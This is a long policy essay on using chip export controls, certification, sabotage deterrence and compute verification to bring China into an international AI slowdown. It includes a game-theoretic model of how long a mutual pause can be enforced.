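The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 but has never said what limits on Chinese AI development would get the restrictions lifted. This is denial, which keeps an outsider behind regardless of what it does. Controls become leverage if the outsider can end them by joining an agreement, as a country could escape Nordhaus's tariff by joining the club.

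Anthropic wants chip controls to keep China well behind in AI, and expects that lead to help in talks on safety. These aims conflict if the same controls have to serve both. If Chinese officials expect the controls to stay whatever they sign, accepting limits on AI development would only put China at a further disadvantage.

### When a control gives an outsider a reason to join

Suppose a control costs the outsider *D*, and joining a slowdown costs it *C*, after subtracting whatever it gains from the members' own restraint. The outsider thinks the control will apply with probability *s* if it refuses and will end with probability *r* if it joins. Refusing costs it *sD*, and joining costs it *C* + (1 − *r*)*D*, so it joins only if

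(*r* + *s* − 1)*D* > *C*

| Chance the control applies if it refuses | Chance the control ends if it joins | Share of *D* that counts as a reason to join |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes pure denial, where the outsider faces the control whether or not it joins, so making the control harsher does not help bring it in. The row above describes a government so erratic that its controls come and go regardless of what the outsider does.

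Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, says Washington can either bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them robustly, though Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely. That path could easily give Washington the least leverage if the controls leaked when China refused a deal and stayed in place when it accepted one.

Members can still pursue both aims with different controls. They could permanently deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines, which nobody can take back after delivery, and offer it rented computing power, which a data center can cut off in a day. Rented chips are important enough to China to serve as an incentive. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s.

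### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) proposed in October that the United States offer not to throttle China if it agrees to pacing. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington has to be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal under which American developers slow down too. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in March 2025, they had called international collaboration the rational response to China's progress, and the newer proposal adds a penalty if China refuses.

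Beijing could see even equal limits on speed as keeping China permanently in second place. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 14 months to cover a gap that now takes it seven. A common ceiling, as in Plan A, would avoid this because China could catch up while the United States waited.

Rented computing power is probably what Washington could restrict most quickly. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, is already late with a model it had expected to release in November. The effect would be smaller for companies that rely less on foreign data centers, and Huawei's chips may fill part of the gap by 2027,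 so the threat of a cutoff will probably weaken with time.

The Commerce Department's November rule could provide leverage over Chinese developers, but it currently doesn't. The department will review license applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that it has not said what it will consider, so a Chinese developer can't know what would get a license for the data center it uses. The department could say that it will approve an operator's application if the operator's Chinese customers accept outside testing and a limit on training. Some existing operators need permission by February 17, 2027, which would be a natural deadline for such an offer.

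### Whether Beijing would believe it

Washington's threat of export controls is fairly believable because many American officials want to hold China back anyway. This also makes its promise to lift the controls hard to believe, because if they help the United States stay ahead, it will be tempted to keep them after China has signed the agreement.

Beijing has recent reasons to doubt both. China retaliated against Trump's tariffs in 2025, and he backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) expects American chip controls to outlast China's power over rare earths. If so, the threat of chip controls will get stronger as other countries find new suppliers of rare earths, at least until Chinese chips improve.

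The United States has been willing to lift chip controls for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that by December it had approved a more powerful chip, the H200. China did not have to restrain its AI development at all in return. A government that lifts controls for money has less to offer later in exchange for a slowdown.

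A president's promise may also not last. Tech Policy Press reported that the administration was loosening controls on finished chips in early 2026 while Congress was trying to tighten them. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach more controls to the annual defense bill. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate about slowing down want to contain China. Officials who share that view would put *r* close to zero, so no threat would persuade them to join.

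An act of Congress would make the promise more believable than an executive order would. The two governments could also exchange chips for restraint in installments, so neither would risk much at any step.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful test of Goldstein and Salib's argument because Japan formally accepted a weaker position than the United States and Britain. All three countries were then building battleships they could barely afford, and Japan's navy was taking about a third of its government's budget. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

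The United States threatened to keep building ships, and Japan could not keep up. At the opening of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships, 15 of them under construction. Because those 15 were already in the yards, Japan could believe that the United States would finish them if talks failed, and could watch it break them up if talks succeeded. A promise to supply chips lacks this advantage because the supplier remains free to stop.

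Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its delegates could settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that. Japan accepted, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong American bases nearby, a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its home waters, the region Japan cared about most.

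The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A second treaty in 1930 limited those too, and many Japanese officers found its ratios humiliating. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the first treaty, after the United States and Britain had refused it parity. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as that treaty had allowed.

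This history supports Goldstein and Salib's emphasis on *permanent* second place. Japan accepted an inferior position when the alternative was worse, but the treaty gave it no way to improve that position. The American threat had also faded, since Congress did not authorize building the navy up to treaty limits until 1934. But a better ratio might not have saved the agreement, because Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the officers who opposed naval limits had gained influence at home.

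AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the United States tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own, and so keep a fixed advantage in compute. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which would roughly double the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. The scheme would still leave China behind indefinitely, so by itself it would probably not secure a lasting slowdown.

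A ratio of 5:3 would be a much larger concession now than it was in 1922. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so reaching 5:3 would mean more than quadrupling China's compute relative to America's. The United States is very unlikely to offer that, but it could offer a common limit on the largest training runs, which would leave its advantage in serving customers intact.

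### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making access to chips and markets depend on safety rules. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. It would judge each country's regulation, leaving national regulators to oversee companies.

Certified countries would refuse imports if AI from an uncertified country was part of their supply chain, and could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. Under the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. A supplier that sold chips to an outsider could then lose access to its other markets. Unlike most treaties, the plan wouldn't depend on members being willing to punish a violator, because the penalties would apply unless members acted together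 to prevent them.

The same rule could make the organization fragile. If a large market such as the United States left, other members would have to choose between cutting off trade with it and weakening the rules. Trager and colleagues warn that such an exit could start a cascade. They suggest that a small group of countries could start the organization and add others later. They also suggest that it could inspect companies for governments that lack the staff, which would make joining easier for countries like Malaysia that host data centers but have small regulators.

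The plan sets safety standards, but it could also support a speed limit. In one version, governments would require a license for any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Members could later make the license harder to get. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the limit by moving its frontier program into the military. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had helped design an imported washing machine.

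An open club that published its terms of entry would offer outsiders much the same bargain without a new organization. The main difference is that the club's existing members would decide whether a country had met the terms, and they may find reasons to keep a rival out, while an independent organization could certify a country that the members disliked. Amodei's coalition, for example, would be open in principle, but its members would judge whether China had given up AI-powered repression.

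That independence has limits when dealing with a great power. One model for the plan is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that enforce them badly. China belongs to it, which suggests that Beijing can accept outside assessment of its regulation. But when the task force suspended Russia in 2023, it did not blacklist the country. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too. If China earned a certificate and still could not buy chips, the plan would again be a policy of denial.

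### Deterrence by sabotage

Members could also try to restrain an outsider by threatening to sabotage its AI program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it could control the system. In their view, the rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not try to dominate them with AI.

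The sabotage would begin with spying and covert attacks that degrade training. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies, then missiles, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country could not protect itself by putting its data centers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

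This approach does not require the outsider to agree to anything, or anyone to keep a promise to supply chips. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and because without verification or the threat of force, each side would continue in secret. They also reject an American attempt at monopoly, since China would not wait for it to succeed.

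It is unclear which AI projects would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI capabilities improve gradually, and a large training run may be producing an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds as an open-ended problem. They suggest inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday services, but inspections would require much of the cooperation that the outsider has refused.

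Covert sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an accident, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for an attacker, but it means a developer might never realize that a failed run was a warning, or might blame a rival for an accident. If the developer had backups of its model, a cyberattack might delay it by only a few weeks. The attacker would then have to keep attacking or use more violent means against a country with nuclear weapons.

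Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should work on making the standoff stable. That is a good argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to enforce a slowdown. The threat of sabotage also falls most heavily on the leading country, currently the United States. If the democracies used chip controls to extend their lead indefinitely, China could see that as the attempt at dominance that sabotage is meant to stop.

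### What an offer would have to contain

Any offer to China should have terms its government could meet without changing the political system. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Any limits on Chinese developers should therefore apply to American developers too, preferably from the same day.

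The offer would also need to give China a way to move out of second place, such as a common ceiling or a fixed date for revising unequal limits. Japan's experience suggests that the offer should also make China feel secure while it is still behind. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could reveal the location of submarines and mobile missile launchers. An American promise not to use AI this way might be worth more to Beijing than extra chips, although compliance would be very hard to check.

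Chips are an awkward reward for slowing AI development because China could use them to accelerate it. Members could require that China use the chips only to serve customers, or they could rent China computing power and cut it off if China broke the limits. Beijing would be reluctant to depend entirely on rented machines, so the offer might have to include some chips that China would own, delivered in installments as it complied. Installments would protect the United States if the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is right that Beijing has little willingness to keep commitments on AI safety.

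Members should state in advance which controls would end if China joined, which would stay, and what would happen if it refused. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping slowdown agreement unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. A first exchange could therefore cover a single activity, such as fully automated AI research. Washington would find it hardest to offer China a way out of second place, because many supporters of the controls want to keep it there.

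## Checking compliance inside and outside the group

An offer of chips in exchange for restraint works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping its promise. Members of an agreement can let inspectors into their data centers, open their sales and electricity records, and order companies to answer questions. Nobody can demand this of states outside the agreement, so members have to monitor those states from a distance.

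Members also need to learn different things about an outsider than about each other. Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping its commitments, and an outsider has made none. An undeclared cluster (a group of chips that work together) violates the agreement only if it belongs to a member. If it is in an outsider's territory, members mainly want to know how much it adds to the outsider's program. For example, democracies that want to slow down by less than their lead over China need to estimate Chinese progress to within a few months.

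| Agreement | What members check about each other | What they watch for outside |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown among democracies | Whether developers keep to agreed tests and waiting periods | China's progress, and restricted work moving abroad |
| US-China limit on training | Whether any run exceeds the limit, in known or hidden data centers | New programs in third countries |
| MIRI's halt | The same for much smaller runs, and banned research | Any sizable cluster or chip factory |
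| Middle-power pact not to host restricted training | What foreign customers do in members' data centers | Other countries offering to host it |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking compliance into four questions: whether the declared computing took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centers are also doing undeclared computing, and whether anyone has hidden data centers. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

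Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could eventually help answer all four questions. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it. To check a state outside the group, members would often have only national intelligence and satellite images. Baker and colleagues consider satellite imaging too easy to evade to count as a layer.

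The table draws mainly on their assessments and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024).

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Does it work without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a state says its chips are | Ready | No |
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Ready for new chips, patchy for old ones | Partly, through foreign suppliers |
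| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready | No |
| Checks on computing | Whether a cluster did the declared work | Mostly still in research | No |
| Hardware guarantees | What a chip did, or that it cannot do certain things | Not secure enough yet | Only if the outsider accepts such chips |
| Embedded evaluators | What a developer is planning and training | Ready, but new to AI | No |
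| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Ready | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Partly |
| Satellite images | Large data centers | Ready | Yes |
| Electricity data | Large, steady power use | Ready | Rarely, because utilities hold the records |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use | Yes |

### Locating the chips

Members would first declare their data centers and the chips inside them. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

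Sales records help show whether the declarations are complete. If manufacturers shipped 500,000 chips to a country and its data centers declare 480,000, inspectors can ask about the other 20,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many chips such records can account for today. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding the chips themselves is harder than finding their owners. Epoch AI's catalog of individual data centers, which includes only large sites, covers about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips.

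If members tracked every new chip from the factory onward, hidden stocks would mostly consist of chips sold before the agreement. Tracking works less well for an outsider such as China, which makes some of its own chips and obtains others through smugglers.

### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector looking at a rack of chips cannot tell whether they are running a model for customers or training a new one. One solution is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified. At half the chips' top speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A training run of that size would break MIRI's proposed limit, but it is only about 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations. Leaving 5% of chip time unverified may therefore be acceptable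 for limiting the pace of frontier training, but not for enforcing a strict halt.

Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust. They could also use network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips, to see whether the traffic fits the declared task. Power sensors could reveal chips drawing more power than the task requires.

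Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. Each group could still answer customers' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Most other methods of this kind are further off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network tap that rivals could trust, and does not cover hidden chips.

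### Hardware guarantees

Manufacturers could also build the checks into the chips. A chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it ran, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license. Baker and colleagues think current chips are probably not secure enough for this, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

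A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would instead put a separate security processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Each bloc would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors testing one device in every thousand would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

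This is the only technical method that could limit an outsider's computing without inspectors on its territory, but it would work only if the outsider kept buying the members' chips. The outsider would have good reason to refuse them, since the same hardware might let members spy on its data centers or shut them down. China already rejects some American chips and has many older ones that lack this hardware.

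### People who know what a laboratory is doing

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might reveal what the project is doing. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without including everyone who built or maintained the data centers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US securities regulator does. The regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Offers of asylum for whistleblowers and their families could reach people working in a non-member state's program. But unlike employees in a member state, those people could not meet inspectors privately at work, and they would probably face harsher punishment if caught.

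Embedded evaluators, like those Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic, can learn what a developer intends to do as well as what its chips are doing. The closest precedent is in nuclear power, where regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US plant since 1978. Evaluators can also interview staff and compare their accounts, although Baker and colleagues are unsure how often interviews would expose people who had agreed to lie.

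All these methods will weaken as AI takes over more research. A secret project now needs both chips and scarce experts, but Scher warns that it may later need only chips.

### Watching from a distance

Satellite imagery works well for finding large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software identified every data center above ten megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. An image can show that a data center exists and suggest its size, but it can't show what the data center is computing.

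Members can learn more by testing the models an outsider releases. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers can study them without permission. An unexplained jump in ability might point to hidden work, though testing would not reveal a program that released nothing.

Members would depend on intelligence services to monitor unreleased models. Baker and colleagues note that if the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third state with weak intelligence services could expect each to look for cheating by the other. If China did not join, members would rely heavily on what Washington told them about Chinese progress. That could cause disputes, since estimates of the American lead already differ widely.

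### The same cluster in two countries

Suppose a company in a member state has an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s. At half speed it could finish a 10²⁶ training run in about four months. Sales records might show that the company bought more chips than it declared. Inspectors could use satellite images to find a likely building, and the local utility could confirm a steady load of about ten megawatts. With a court order, inspectors could then enter, count the chips, read the logs and question the staff. If the company had broken the rules, the government could cut off the power.

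If the same cluster were in a state outside the agreement, satellite images might still show the building, but members could not get the utility's records or enter the site. Foreign sales records would not include the chips if they were made locally. Members might know that the data center existed without knowing whether it was being used to train a frontier model or to recommend products to shoppers.

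A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about half a percent of China's total, as implied by Epoch AI's figures. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is about 130 times the size of that cluster. Missing the cluster would therefore barely change the members' view of Chinese progress. In a country with no frontier program, however, a cluster of that size might be the first sign of one.

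The member state looks much easier to check partly because its government wants to find the cluster. If the government had built it, the sales records might be false and the local police might not help. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when someone hides a site, inspectors cannot rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in checking research restrictions.

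Membership still gives other states the right to ask for a visit, and a refusal would be a warning. But states may hesitate to use that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors enter any site in a member state at short notice, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested such an inspection.

### What better algorithms do to compute limits

Limiting compute is useful because training a dangerous model takes many chips. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need little more than 1,000 in four years. Satellite images reliably reveal only much larger clusters.

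Members could lower the limit to keep up, but they would have many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above ten megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Most are not AI data centers, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Members could inspect small sites in each other's territory, but small sites in outside states would be almost impossible to detect.

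Restricting research could slow this process, but it is harder to verify than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half the innovations behind two leading models. But many promising ideas fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually have to test them on clusters that are easier to find. Inspectors could also check the code for large training runs on known clusters, to stop a secret group from using its discoveries there.

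Models can also improve without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a limit on training would not cover those gains. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier while governments prepare defenses against capabilities that will later become cheap.

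### When proof of compliance exposes too much

Inspections can also reveal things that a state has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that could arm and another that wants assurance that it isn't. A deal must give the monitoring state enough access that it would probably detect cheating, but not so much that what it learns about the other's defenses gives it a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

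Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Access | Chance of detecting a violation | Military harm to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | 30% | 0 |
| Inspection of declared data centers | 60% | 3 |
| Inspection of any site | 85% | 8 |

Suppose two rivals each want an 80% chance of detection and will accept harm of no more than 5. They cannot agree on any row. Two allies who want only a 50% chance of detection and do not expect to fight each other could accept either kind of inspection.

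Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The naval treaties avoided the problem because spies could count battleships without inspections.

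In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from technical experts. The two governments avoided the issue in the Partial Test Ban Treaty by leaving out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

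AI data centers are a difficult case because the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyze intelligence. Daley warns that even limited reports on chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, especially when AI combines the reports with other data. The inspected state then restricts access, which makes the other side less certain, so it demands more. Daley wants technical bodies to test in advance what each method reveals besides compliance.

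Devices that report only whether a declared run stayed within the limit could reduce the harm in the table's second row. They would help much less with the third row, where inspectors search military sites for undeclared clusters.

### Allies, rivals and trust

The trade-off does make verification easier among allies, who already share some intelligence. An American inspector in a Dutch data center would not worry the Dutch armed forces much, though companies would still want to keep trade secrets from foreign competitors. Allies would also be good partners for developing verification methods. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together.

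Allies need verification less than rivals do. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked whether the United States would pause if AI became too risky, wondered whether China would pause too. Inspectors in American and European laboratories cannot answer that question. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly objects to relying on embedded evaluators, who help inside a company but not between rivals. In her view, Washington and Beijing can do without trust or perfect verification if they have enough evidence to make cheating a bad bet and agree in advance which warning signs would require them to slow down.

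AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that rivals could check each other's compliance now by placing inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could enter the buildings and read messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Companies already collect most of these records. American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases, so broad access between adversaries has a precedent.

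AI Frontiers responds to the objection that inspectors would learn trade secrets by arguing that states can steal most of them anyway. This is only partly convincing, because spies get some secrets some of the time, while these inspectors would get nearly all of them legally. China would also gain more than the United States, because it is behind and has more to learn. If Chinese inspectors took home American methods, China could catch up faster, which would shorten any pause the United States could afford if the deal collapsed. This would matter less while a common ceiling was in place.

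The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control because it regards AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that governments can count and cap. It thinks the real contest is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a good objection to an agreement that limits capability directly, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, because inspectors can count chips.

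Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections after a change in domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a state that had expected a rival to cheat may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification when a leadership transition or social unrest makes the rival's intentions uncertain. Because such openings are hard to predict and many of the technical methods still need years of research, governments would have to start the research before they knew whether a rival would ever agree to use them.

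## Secret advances and how long an agreement can last

Detecting a violation helps only if the other members still have time to respond. A secret advance is covert work on AI capabilities by a state that has agreed to stop such work. The response window is the time its partners have to detect that work and respond to it before they lose their position.

Agreements can also fail in plain sight, when a member withdraws or a state that never joined catches up. Bringing in another state affects each threat differently:

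| Threat | How the members would learn of it | Effect of bringing in another state |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider catches up | Intelligence and released models | Ends the threat from that state as an outsider |
| A member cheats in secret | Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Adds a state that could cheat |
| A member leaves openly | Its own announcement | Adds a state that could leave |

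If China joined a slowdown among democracies, it would go from openly running its program at full speed to promising to stop, and that promise might be false. That is usually a good trade, because inspectors would gain access and a secret program would have to stay small enough to hide. But the United States would probably slow down for longer because of China's promise, so it would lose more if the promise was false.

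### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan calculates how much monitoring would keep two countries to a pause. The calculation assumes that the outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, the outcome is worth 3.2 to that country and 0.6 to the one that waits.

These payoffs come from invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at 4. The two countries split control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it.

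Suppose monitoring would expose a cheating country at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheat that succeeds gets 3.2. If a finding arrives in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average, while complying is worth 2.5. Both figures leave out the cost of monitoring, which a country pays either way. Complying is at least as good if

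2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, which means *m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month. The threat to restart is believable in this example because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait only 0.6.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. It costs each country 27*m*, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs costs no more than that:

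0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556, which means *w* ≥ 6.89 months

With a 12-month window and the least monitoring that deters cheating, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, and the average wait for a finding would be 31 months. Cheating is deterred because success would leave a country only 0.7 better off than complying, while exposure would leave it 1.5 worse off. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government unsure how much its rival values winning would have good reason to worry about the 68% chance of success.

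Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but that game can still end in a race.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Both countries keep adding chips while their models stay frozen. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has to close the same gap, so it takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

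| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both would prefer to race, which is worth 1.0, even though the visible gap between their models would not have changed. A fixed inspection standard would also fail, because detection after ten months would be soon enough for a violation that began at the start of the pause but too late for one that began a year in.

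Changing the terms moves the date:

| Change | Window needed in months | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and each country willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned restart at month 36 would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start, because it needs a longer window than the 12 months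 available at the beginning.

The dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect, because nobody has measured the cost of monitoring or how much governments would value control. Gan also assumes that a cheating follower secretly runs its whole normal program. If it could hide only a tenth of its compute, then in the model its research would run at about a third of the usual speed, so the window would be longer.

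The result also depends on what counts as losing. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited all 36 months, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because it has more computing power. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because a country could use it for cyberattacks.

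The danger of racing affects both whether the leader can credibly threaten to restart and how long a pause lasts. When Gan uses the takeoff model's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a violation, so its threat is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little more than racing that it holds for only a few days.

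Members could keep the window from shrinking by adding no more chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint control, which would make such a limit possible. But the two governments expect to keep building data centers under that plan, and its five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows. The governments would need a chip limit, much cheaper monitoring or some other protection.

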